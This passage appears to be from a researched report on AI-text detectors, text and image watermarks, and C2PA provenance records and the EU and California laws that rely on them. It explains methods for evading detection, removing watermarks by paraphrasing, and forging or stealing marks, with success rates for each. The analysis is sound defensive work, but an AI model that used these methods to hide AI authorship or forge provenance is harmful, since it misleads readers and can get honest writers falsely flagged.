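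RADAR's results show how large this gap can be. In Masrour and colleagues' tests, it caught 62.4% of paraphrased texts from RAID, a public test set, at a 5% false positive rate. It caught only 5.05% of humanized student essays at the same false positive rate, about as many as random flagging would. At its default threshold it caught 79% of those essays, but it also wrongly flagged 52% of human writers. Wang, Zhu and Chen found a similarly low catch rate on federal texts in 2026. The attack in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* had already cut RADAR's detection rate sharply.

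Newer methods make the simulated attacker more varied. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) updates the attacker and the detector in the same training step, so the attacks start easy and get harder as both improve. In *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), the attacker keeps its earlier rewrites and uses them to write more human-like ones. These attackers adapt to the detector during training, which is more realistic than using a fixed set of paraphrases. But once training stops, an outside attacker can work on the finished detector for as long as they like.

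Even simple training of this kind can help against familiar attacks. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports that detectors trained only on unaltered text did much worse on paraphrases, while those trained on text paraphrased once also held up on text paraphrased twice. Training on the double paraphrases added little. Both training and testing used automatic paraphrasing, so the result doesn't show how these detectors would handle a rewriter trained to beat them.

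Detectors can perform worse on unfamiliar text even when no one is trying to evade them. Macko (2025), in *mdok of KInIT*, trained a detector partly on texts in which lookalike characters replaced ordinary letters. Its AUROC was 0.997 on the contest's validation texts but 0.70 on a mixture of 18 other datasets. A comparable detector trained without the altered texts scored 0.65 on that mixture. The altered texts may have helped a little, but Macko also gave the better detector more ordinary training data and used the same mixture to choose the final version.

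Training on attacked AI text can also create new false positives. If a detector sees paraphrased text only in its AI examples, it can learn to treat paraphrasing as a sign of AI and flag people who used a grammar checker or paraphraser on their own work. When *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) altered human and AI texts in the same way, apparent improvements in AUROC disappeared, and in the worst case detectors misclassified all of the altered human texts. Masrour and colleagues tried to prevent this by also running human essays through humanizers and labelling them as human. Leaving those essays out made the detector slightly worse at catching humanized AI text at a 5% FPR.

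### The shortage of reliable labels

Retraining works best when an operator quickly learns which classifications were wrong. Email users report missed spam every day, but few readers learn whether AI wrote an essay, so few can report a detector's mistakes.

Karr and colleagues couldn't tell whether Pangram's flags on their own data were correct or false. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, including 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Theologians may have used AI more often, or recent theological writing may simply look more like AI text to the detector. That Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts suggests the subject alone wasn't the cause, but it doesn't show which recent authors used AI.

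An operator who used these verdicts to retrain the detector would risk reinforcing its mistakes. Suppose the detector wrongly flags a theologian's abstract and the operator adds it to the training data as AI text. The next version will be more likely to flag similar writing. Confessions and disciplinary findings give better labels, but they mostly cover texts that someone already suspected, so they provide little information about humanized essays that went unnoticed.

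Developers can avoid some of this by making their own labelled examples. Emi and Spero (2024) describe one way to do so, hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors, in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They start with text they know is human, find passages that the detector wrongly flags, and have a language model write a counterpart, or mirror, to each. A mirror of a restaurant review, for example, has the same business, star rating and approximate length. Training on both versions helps the detector distinguish human from AI writing in the hardest cases.

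This method fixes false positives better than it finds new attacks. Human text from before chatbots is plentiful and reliably labeled, though it may grow less representative as people's writing changes. To make examples of evasive text, the developer needs access to the tool that produces it. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial humanizer, but a developer can't buy the output of a private model that a spam operation trained for itself, and may not know the model exists.

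Regular public tests can partly replace user reports. The leaderboard that Wang, Zhu and Chen studied runs 33 known AI texts through 11 humanizers each month and publishes the rewritten texts with scores from seven detectors. Detector companies can use these labelled texts to find what their detectors miss, but humanizer companies can also use them to see which detectors still catch their output. The tests miss private tools, so they give early warning only of attacks that are already on sale.

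### Old versions of open detectors

A company that runs its detector as a service can switch off an old version for everyone. The Decoder reported that Pangram 3 would stay available until 30 September 2026, and that customers would then have to move to the new version. The publisher of an open detector cannot do this, because people can copy the weights and run them without contacting the publisher.

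Some people will therefore keep using detectors that should have been retired. Wang, Zhu and Chen could still run OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector in 2026. Its AUROC on unhumanized AI drafts was 0.44, so it tended to rank human text as more AI-like than AI text. Jabarian and Imas had found that the base version of the same detector flagged about 90% of human passages even at a threshold of 0.9. A teacher who used an old copy without knowing these results could falsely accuse nearly every student in a class.

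Attackers can keep old versions of a detector. If the publisher only lightly retrains the detector, a model trained to beat the old version may already pass the new one. If the new version relies on different traces of AI generation, attackers have to start again, but they can download it the day it comes out.

A publisher could slow attackers by using each new version of a detector privately and releasing it only when a replacement is ready. Outsiders could then check past decisions, while attackers could train only against retired versions. The delay would protect the current detector only to the extent that it differed from its predecessor, so the publisher would have to test how well attacks on one version work against the next.

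## Watermarks when anyone can run the detector

An operator who retrains a detector has to keep finding differences between AI and human writing, and those differences may shrink as models improve. A watermark is a difference that the company running the model adds deliberately, so it doesn't disappear just because the model gets better at imitating human writing.

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* illustrates watermarking with coin tosses. Suppose a program generates heads and tails from a secret number, the key. Half the results are heads, and nobody without the key can tell them from real tosses. Anyone with the key can regenerate the sequence and check whether a given set of results matches it. Real tosses have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 results in a row.

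Sadasivan and colleagues' ceiling on detectors still applies, but the total variation distance (TV) it depends on changes when the detector has the key. Without the key, TV is 0 because the program's tosses and real ones have identical distributions, but with the key it is close to 1 for a long enough sequence.

### How a text watermark works

In the simplest text watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a function uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary in two before the model picks each word. The generator then makes the words in one part, which contains a share γ of the vocabulary, somewhat more likely. The same key and previous word always give the same split, but the split changes as the previous word changes, so no word is favoured throughout the text.

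The detector uses the key to repeat every split, then counts how many of the T words in the text were favoured. If this count is g, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A writer who doesn't know the key will use about γT favoured words by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z measures how many standard deviations the observed count is above γT.

In a 200-word text with γ = 0.5, a human writer would use about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the model used 130, z is 30/7.07, or 4.2, which roughly one human text in 70,000 would reach by chance. If someone then rewrites the text and only 112 favoured words remain, the score falls to 1.7, which about one human text in 20 would reach. A detector set to a 1% FPR flags only texts with at least 117 favoured words, so it misses the rewritten text.

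Someone editing at random would have to change about 37% of the words to cause this fall. Each changed word also changes the split for the next word, so a word keeps its status only if neither it nor the word before it is changed. If the split depended on the previous three words instead of one, changing about 20% would be enough. Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, and at the same rate of favoured words, the rewritten text would score 4.2 again if it were about 1,250 words long.

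Favouring words changes how the model writes, at least slightly. The companies that now watermark text mostly use methods that leave each word's overall probability unchanged and replace only the random number that decides between words. In one such method, Gumbel-max, the key and the preceding words give every candidate word a number r between 0 and 1. If p is the word's probability, the generator picks the word with the largest value of

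r^(1/p)

Suppose the next word is "overcast" with probability p = 0.6 or "grey" with p = 0.4, and their numbers r are 0.5 and 0.8. The generator chooses the word with the higher r^(1/p). These values are 0.32 and 0.57, so it writes "grey". Across many contexts with the same probabilities, it still chooses "grey" 40% of the time, but the chosen words tend to have high r. The detector recomputes r for each word and adds up −log(1 − r), which averages 1 per word in human text and more in watermarked text.

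### What the mark can and can't identify

A watermark works only where the model could have chosen a different word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as an example. Only one word is right after "Principia", so the choice carries no information about the key. Computer code and mathematics contain many such places. The mark is also weak when Claude has only corrected someone's grammar, because the person chose nearly all the words.

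Watermarks are much fairer to human writers than detectors that look for traces of AI writing. A second-language writer's predictable prose has no connection to the watermark's key, so it is no more likely to match than anyone else's. The operator can also calculate the false positive rate from the test instead of estimating it from a sample of human writing that may differ from the writing the detector will check.

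A watermark match doesn't establish misconduct. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the translation will carry a full watermark because Claude chose every English word. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't be used to distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

### Removing a mark without the detector

OpenAI's tests of its text watermark, textGrain, show how quickly editing can weaken a mark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a 1% false positive rate, the company detected about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. According to a Chinese news report, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026), detection in 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

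An attacker can also have another model rewrite the whole text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested this on a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. After a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrased the marked texts, the true positive rate fell to 34.9% for one watermarked model and 57.0% for another. The paraphrases stayed much closer to the originals than a second answer to the same prompt would have.

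Some newer watermarks attach the signal to the meaning of a passage instead of its exact words, so synonyms disturb it less. In tests reported in *PASA* (2026), word-based marks lost much of their strength when a program replaced words, while a meaning-based one held up better, especially when a paraphraser also changed the word order. *SAMark* (2026) compared a sentence-level mark with ten others and found it had the highest detection rates under most attacks. These results are promising against general-purpose rewriting, but a rewriter trained on the detector's scores would be a harder test.

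The watermarking task at PAN's 2026 contest also tests blind removal. *Overview of PAN 2026* describes how each team's program adds a watermark to existing text, the organisers alter the text in undisclosed ways, and the program then tries to detect its watermark. The organisers judge how noticeable the watermark is and how well it survives. They run both the marking and the detection in a sealed environment, so the program can't carry over a record of which texts it marked. Because the programs work on existing text, their methods could also mark human writing.

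Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under two conditions, an attacker can remove any watermark without badly damaging the content. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered text is still a good answer to the prompt. The attacker also needs a way to make small random changes that often keep the answer good and that can turn any good answer into any other in a practical amount of time.

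The attacker makes a change to the watermarked text, keeps it if the answer is still good, and repeats. After enough rounds, the result is close to a random choice from all the good answers. A watermark with a low false positive rate must be absent from nearly all good answers, or the detector would flag people who wrote their own, so it is almost certainly absent from the attacker's text too.

Secrecy doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker doesn't need the key or the detector, or even to know which watermark the company used. The assumptions are least realistic when a prompt has few good answers, but such texts have little room for a watermark anyway. Under the proof, the attack preserves the text's quality but not necessarily its exact meaning, so someone who needs to keep particular claims has fewer changes to choose from than a student who would accept any good essay on the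 topic. The result also concerns attackers who are prepared to make many changes, so it doesn't rule out a watermark that survives copying, pasting and light editing.

Attackers have also removed image watermarks without a detector. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner altered the frequency patterns where a robust watermark has to be embedded, without knowing the scheme or getting any feedback. Afterwards, even the most resistant watermark they tested was detectable in only 43% of images.

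### What publishing the detector adds

The music industry ran an early test of public detection in 2000, when the Secure Digital Music Initiative challenged people to remove watermarks from songs and let them submit the results to a detector. Attackers had no description of the watermarking method, but *Position* (2026), a paper about watermarks for 3D scenes, says the detector's responses often gave them enough information to work out how to evade it. The paper warns that attackers with a complete public detector can also compute which changes erase a mark and which counterfeit it.

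Milis and colleagues measured both kinds of attack on text. The table gives the success rates for removing and forging a watermark that favours words, and for forging a Gumbel-max one:

| Attack | No detector | Verdicts only | A score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove favoured-word mark, 10% of words changed | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Remove favoured-word mark, whole text rewritten | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
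| Forge favoured-word mark, whole text rewritten | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forge Gumbel-max mark, 10% of words changed | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forge Gumbel-max mark, whole text rewritten | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |

Publishing everything about a watermark detector helps attackers little in removing a watermark by rewriting, but it helps them a great deal in forging one. If attackers see only yes-or-no verdicts, forgery remains very difficult, because an unmarked text gets the same "no" after every change and they can't tell which changes helped.

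A public checking service can therefore be much less dangerous than a public key if it limits what it returns. If it gives the exact probability of a match occurring by chance, an attacker can remove one word, see how the probability changes, and estimate that word's score. Milis and colleagues found this about as useful as seeing the token scores directly. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found a mark.

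An attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts can still forge a watermark in one crude way, by rewriting a human text until some version happens to match the key. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this would take about 1,000 independent versions on average. An operator could raise that to a million by setting the rate at one in a million, but the detector would then miss more short or edited watermarked texts.

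### Why forgery can do more harm

Removing a watermark leaves AI text like text that was never watermarked. Readers already have to allow for unmarked AI text, because some models don't add watermarks. A forged watermark, however, gives readers false evidence of where a text came from, and they have good reason to believe it because matches rarely happen by chance.

Attackers who can forge a watermark can raise the FPR, whereas against ordinary detectors they could only lower the TPR. Suppose a checker with an FPR of 0.1% examines 100,000 human texts and wrongly flags 100. If someone forges the mark on another 1,000 human texts, false flags rise to 1,100, and the operator's published FPR understates an honest writer's risk of being wrongly flagged.

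Milis and colleagues worry mostly about attackers who want to blame a company, for example by making its model appear to have written a defamatory sentence about a named person. This can be easy even without a detector. The attacker gets the model to write a harmless paragraph, then swaps in a name or deletes the word "not". In the 200-word example, changing one word affects at most two of the favoured words, so the score falls from 4.2 to no less than about 4.0. The score correctly reflects that the model wrote nearly all of the text, even though the attacker's edit made it defamatory.

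Forging a mark onto an entirely human-written text takes more work. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev did it without a detector in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). They sent many prompts to a watermarked model and noted which words followed which others unusually often. This gave them an approximate list of the favoured words for each context. They could then forge and remove watermarks with an average success rate of over 80%, after spending less than $50 on queries.

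That result complicates Milis and colleagues' comparison because their near-zero figures for forgery without a detector leave out attackers who first study a large sample of marked text. At least for favoured-word marks, keeping the detector secret prevents forgery less well than those figures suggest. Jovanović and colleagues' percentages don't directly apply to newer methods that leave each word's overall probability unchanged.

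An attacker may be able to misuse an image watermark without breaking it. Google's detector checks whether Google's AI generated or edited a picture. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of police violence could have an AI tool make a trivial edit, then circulate the watermarked copy as proof that the scene is fake. According to *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026), the detector can identify the marked regions of a partly edited image. This should help when the edit is local and the person checking looks at more than the overall result.

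### Detectors with a separate public key

Ideally, anyone could check for a watermark but only the company could make one. Digital signatures already work this way. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to sign.

Researchers have built text watermarks from signatures, but Milis and colleagues describe serious limits in the designs so far. One design needs an unbroken stretch of the original text to survive, so scattered edits can destroy the watermark. Another is impractical for text that allows few word choices. Surviving edits also conflicts with detecting tampering. A mark that survives light editing will usually survive the deletion of "not", and a signature that breaks when someone deletes "not" will also break when someone fixes a comma.

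In their own proposal, Milis and colleagues give up the guarantee against forgery and try to make forgery easy to catch. The generator randomly picks one of two keys for each token. The company publishes one key and keeps the other secret.

In a simplified version of the scheme, each key favours half the vocabulary. The generator uses each key for half the words in a 400-word text, and 65% of the time it picks one of that key's favoured words. About 230 words will match the public key and about 230 the private key, compared with about 200 for each in human text. If a forger who can see only the public key changes a human text until 280 words match that key, about 200 will still match the private key.

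| Text | Public matches | Private matches | Public z | Combined z | Difference between the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuinely marked | 230 | 230 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Forged | 280 | 200 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 80 |

The forgery passes the public test and even the combined one. But chance differences between the public and private counts have a standard deviation of only about 14, so a gap of 80 reveals the forgery. Removing the watermark leaves the opposite imbalance, with fewer public matches than private ones. The real system uses scores instead of counts. To estimate how large an imbalance chance would produce, the company randomly flips the sign of each token's score difference many times.

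In the experiments, the strongest forgery attack got nearly every text past the watermark test, and the check for imbalance then caught most of those forgeries. Sharing the signal between two keys also weakens the public test. In the example, a single key would have given a z of 6.0, twice what the public test gives. A newsroom that has only the public key can't check for the imbalance. It would take the forged text for a real one until the company ran its private check, so the design protects a company from false blame better than it protects the first readers.

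### Who watermarks what in late 2026

Anthropic watermarks text from its supported Claude models everywhere, using a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and many earlier models as supported. Six of the earlier models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

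Stellman (2026) complains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't check for this mark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it on their own Claude output. A university could therefore apply for access, but a student it accused would have to rely on someone else to repeat the test.

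OpenAI has been more cautious. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Rijo reports that the company planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks, while developers elsewhere could choose to turn the watermark on. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

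OpenAI says it keeps the text detector off the public web because it might miss watermarks or produce false positives. Milis and colleagues say detectors are usually kept secret for fear of attackers. These two problems need different remedies, because better public explanations of what a result means could reduce the harm from errors but would not stop an attacker.

Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, according to Fan. Google's *SynthID Detector* says the company has open-sourced the text watermark, and Fan reports that OpenAI intends to do the same with textGrain. Both watermarks follow Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than a published classifier could, because outsiders can study the method and try to break it while each company's key stays secret and is easy to replace. A new key doesn't work on text watermarked with the old one, though, so the company has to keep checking for both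 keys.

Anyone can already upload a picture to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it (Google, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Voss reports that Google opened the full SynthID Detector worldwide on 7 October 2026, and that its checks across Google's services now exceed a million a day. The detector covers media from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. InfoQ (2026) also lists the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs as SynthID adopters.

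OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company also attaches signed records, which carry more detail but are easier to lose, for example in a screenshot. Anyone can check an image or audio file with OpenAI's web tool, and developers can automate the check. If the tool finds nothing, it doesn't report that the file came from somewhere else.

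Attackers can also use these public image checkers to test whether a removal method worked. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) reports that internet users have made tools claimed to remove SynthID. The companies evidently think the benefit to everyone else outweighs this risk, but they have not made the same choice for text. In December, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quoted Scott Aaronson, who proposed a forerunner of these text watermarks while working at OpenAI in 2022. He was "gratified" that Europe had passed its marking law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

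### Models that run without a mark

Text watermarks come from the software that chooses among the words a model proposes. That software is separate from the model's weights, so someone who downloads the weights can use software that doesn't add a mark. A developer could instead train the model to produce the mark itself, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which could remove the mark.

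These unmarked models also make it easier to remove other companies' watermarks. A student who asks Claude to reword a ChatGPT essay may erase OpenAI's watermark but will add Anthropic's, whereas an unmarked model adds no watermark of its own. The paraphraser in *WoE Wrote It?* was a free model small enough to run on a good home computer.

Watermarks are harder to check when many companies serve the same open model, even if all of them are honest. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) considers a hypothetical case in which a hundred companies offer the same model, each with its own key and detector. Someone checking a suspicious post would have to ask all hundred. A shared service could run every test at once, but if each test had a 1% FPR, about 63% of human texts would match at least one key. Keeping the total at 1% would require an FPR of about 0.01% per test. In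 the 200-word example, that raises the number of favoured words needed to flag a text from 117 to 127, close to the 130 in the unedited text.

Brookings considers it realistic to aim for a watermark that identifies most AI content from popular models and makes evasion harder, but says it would be of limited use where the stakes are high. That may be enough for a platform estimating how many posts came straight from a few large chatbots. A court examining one disputed letter can learn something from a watermark, though it would still have to ask who put it there. If the letter has no watermark, the court can learn almost nothing from that.

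## Signed provenance records and the laws that depend on them

A watermark can suggest that a company's model wrote most of a letter, but it doesn't record when the letter was written or what happened to it afterwards. A signed provenance record can include both. The record is stored alongside the words or pixels in a file rather than in them, which makes it far harder to forge than a watermark, though it can be lost much more easily.

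The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. Cameras, editing programs and AI services can attach them.

### How a C2PA record works

When an AI service saves a picture, it writes a few statements about it, such as which program made it and when. It also computes a hash, a number derived from the file. With common kinds of hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different number. The service puts the statements and the hash into a claim and signs the claim with a private key. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls this package a manifest. If someone later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program can add its own manifest, so the file carries its history.

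Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one. If the two differ, the file has changed since it was signed. The recipient then uses the signer's public key to verify the signature, and checks whether an authority on C2PA's trusted list issued the signer's certificate.

RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how the two keys relate. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash is 5. (Real numbers are hundreds of digits long.) The signer calculates

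signature = 5⁷ mod 33 = 14

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The checker calculates

14³ mod 33 = 5

This matches the hash, so the signature is valid, and the checker didn't need the 7 to confirm it. With numbers this small, anyone could find 14 by trying every possibility. With a 600-digit number in place of 33, no publicly known method can derive the private key from the public key in a practical amount of time.

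### Why anyone can have the checker

Unlike a detector's score, a failed signature check doesn't show an attacker whether a change helped, so a forger could run the checker a billion times and be no closer to a valid signature. In the example, a forger who guesses 13 gets back 19, and one who guesses 15 gets back 9. Nothing in those results shows that the answer lies between 13 and 15.

Signatures therefore satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle even when the complete checker is public. Publishing a text-watermark detector usually violates the principle, because the detector contains the key used to make the mark.

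Anthropic restricts its text-watermark detector but lets anyone use its free Content Checker to look for a signed record in a file that Claude made.

### How records get lost

Someone who wants to hide a picture's AI origin can remove its provenance record without forging anything. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and saving the file in another format can also remove it. Either takes a few seconds and no skill.

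Honest people also lose provenance records, mostly when they post content online. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a Content Credential to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. Indicator's audit that month found that platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-made posts. Indicator counted visible labels, so some platforms may have kept a record or recognised the content without showing a label.

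C2PA's remedy is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint that leads back to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. According to TechInformed, this can recover a record after someone has removed it from the file. But it also brings back the weaknesses of watermarks, because an attacker can erase the watermark to break the link, or copy it onto a different picture so that the picture leads to the wrong record. A viewer who sees the stored original next to the suspicious copy would probably notice the mismatch.

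### Stolen and misused keys

A signature is only as trustworthy as the signer's control over the private key, so C2PA limits which products can get certificates that its checkers trust. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a programme that assesses the tools that sign and check content and the authorities that issue certificates. According to C2PA, only products that pass can get certificates from authorities on its Trust List. Someone can still write their own signing software and produce a mathematically valid signature, but checkers won't recognise the signer.

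An approved product can still sign something it shouldn't. In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken, even though nobody had stolen a key. In multiple-exposure mode, the camera combined an outside image with a new exposure and signed the result as a photograph. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

Revoking a certificate casts doubt on every honest picture signed with it. Time stamps from an independent authority limit the damage because they let a checker tell whether a picture was signed while the certificate was still valid. C2PA (2025) keeps a separate list of trusted time-stamp authorities for this purpose. But cameras can also sign offline, when they can't get an outside time stamp, and a thief with a stolen key could then set the clock back.

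C2PA froze its interim trust list on 1 January 2026, but content signed with a certificate on that list while the certificate was valid still counts as valid under the old rules. A newsroom checking a record has to know which list it relies on, because products on the old list didn't have to go through the newer assessment.

If an AI model runs on a user's own computer, the signing key would have to be there too. The user could extract it and sign anything, so a record from such a model deserves little trust even if its signature is valid. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires AI companies to keep their keys confidential but makes an exception for local use where that isn't possible.

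### What a valid record can't show

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. If someone photographs a screen showing an AI-made picture, the camera correctly records that it took a photograph. A trustworthy date can show that a flood picture presented as today's is old, but no record can show that the people in a street protest were actors.

Someone could also use an AI record to discredit a genuine photograph, much as they could use an image watermark. A Claude record means only that Claude processed the file, perhaps just to convert it to another format.

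A missing record is harder to interpret. Let q be the share of pictures that are fake and c the share of honest pictures that arrive with a record from a camera. If no fake carries such a record, the chance that a picture without one is fake is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c))

Suppose 10% of the pictures a newsroom receives are fake:

| Honest pictures that arrive with a record | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
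|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

If only 1% of honest pictures arrive with a record, the newsroom learns almost nothing from a missing one, and even at 50% a missing record is weak evidence. Platforms affect this share as much as camera makers do. If 99% of honest pictures started with a record but platforms removed 70% of the records, only about 30% would arrive with one, and the chance in the right-hand column would be 14%.

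If signing reached 99% adoption, the people still sending unsigned pictures would mostly be those with old phones or good reasons to strip identifying data, such as activists under a repressive government. A newsroom would have good reason to doubt unsigned pictures in general, but it would wrongly doubt many of these people.

### What email authentication achieved

Email faced the same problem because its original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make that harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the computers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending domain signs each message with a private key and publishes the public key for receivers to check. With DMARC, the domain's owner tells receivers what to do with a message when neither check confirms the address in the "From" line.

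Goodman and colleagues reported in their 2007 account of Hotmail that when SenderID, an email authentication standard related to SPF, came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. A spammer would register a new domain, publish the right records and send spam that passed every check, because it did come from that domain.

SenderID was still useful, because it let filters judge mail by the reputation of the sending domain. Many filters let through mail from senders that a user has approved, and spammers had exploited this by faking addresses at companies such as Amazon. Once a filter could confirm the domain, it could accept Amazon's real mail and learn over time which other domains sent mail that people wanted, a history that a spammer's new domain lacked.

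By 2007 almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with SenderID. That was fast adoption for a new standard, but far too little for filters to reject all other mail. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three standards. Google applied this to anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Google reported that Gmail users then received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and that senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024.

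Those figures show that senders complied, but not how much spam disappeared. A spammer who authenticates their own domain drops out of the unauthenticated count while sending as much as before. Authentication more clearly helps against impersonation, since a criminal can no longer easily send mail that appears to come from a bank's exact address.

C2PA records could give photographs the same kind of benefit. A news agency that signs its pictures builds a reputation that a forger can't use, and readers can discount signers they've never heard of. But email took about twenty years after SenderID to reach this point, and adoption was easier. A company could comply by changing its server settings, while a photographer may have to buy a new camera. A few mail services could also refuse unsigned bulk mail, but no social platform has yet shown interest in refusing unsigned pictures.

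### The European Union

Governments have begun to require provenance measures like those email companies agreed on among themselves. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act obliges companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation on EUR-Lex gave systems already on the market until 2 December, which has just passed. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Cobalt notes that companies don't have to mark content that was already circulating before 2 August.

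The Act does not prescribe methods. Most of the detail is in the code of practice that Bontcheva and colleagues drafted, which was published on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that the code has since been formally assessed as adequate.

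The code generally requires audio, images, video and text inside files such as PDFs to carry both signed metadata, for which C2PA is the obvious candidate, and an invisible watermark in case the metadata is lost. Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short passages are exempt. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, gives the threshold as 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

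Signatories must also provide a free way to check for their marks, and it must be open to the public if the public may see the content. They can publish a specification, release a downloadable program, or run an online service, so the code doesn't force anyone to hand out a watermark detector that attackers can run in private.

Plain text is the main exception. Because its watermarks are less reliable, the code by Bontcheva and colleagues lets companies limit the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as the groups that can apply to use Anthropic's detector. The restriction is supposed to end once better detectors become standard. It resembles the vetted access that Leibowicz and colleagues proposed in 2021, though the code justifies it more by the risk of misleading results than by the risk of attack.

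The code requires companies to give verified users free, unlimited checks, but it also encourages rate limits as a defence against malicious use. An attacker who steals a journalist's password, as Nation-state Nancy did in Leibowicz and colleagues' example, could run as many checks as they liked unless the company noticed. The harm would depend on how much each check revealed. The code allows results to include the proportion and location of AI content, which would help a forger much more than a plain yes or no.

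Two smaller provisions deal with problems that have hampered closed detectors. Users can ask for a signed, dated copy of a result that includes a hash of what they submitted, so a company can't later deny what its detector reported. Companies that replace a detector must ensure the new one still recognises content they marked earlier.

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

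The code makes detectors that look for traces optional, because Bontcheva and colleagues judged them too immature to meet the Act's requirements. Companies may offer them as an extra for content that has lost its marks, and may restrict the results to experts. European law therefore gives the public a way to check for marks, but lets companies keep their trace detectors secret or not build any.

### California

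California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, after a seven-month delay (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). It originally required each AI company with over a million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool", which only had to recognise content from the company's own system.

Senate Bill 1000, which took effect on 30 September, renamed the tool a "disclosure verification tool". CalMatters's text of the bill also removes the million-user threshold, so small companies now have the same duty. The tool must be free and open to the public, accept an uploaded file or a web address, and be usable from other software. A company can point users to a third party's tool instead of building one.

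Companies may set reasonable limits on access to address demonstrable security risks or prevent malicious use. They could probably cap submissions from someone who sends thousands of near-identical images, but a closed list of experts, like the one Europe permits for text, would be hard to justify.

The California law covers images, video and audio, but not text. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes a statement from the experts who led the drafting of the EU's marking rules, calling the two regimes aligned. That is broadly right for pictures and sound, but not for text. California's law doesn't help a teacher who suspects that an essay is AI-generated, while a teacher in France might be able to apply for access to a company's text detector.

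The law also requires hidden marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Signed metadata can't meet that standard alone because a screenshot removes it, so companies will probably need a watermark too.

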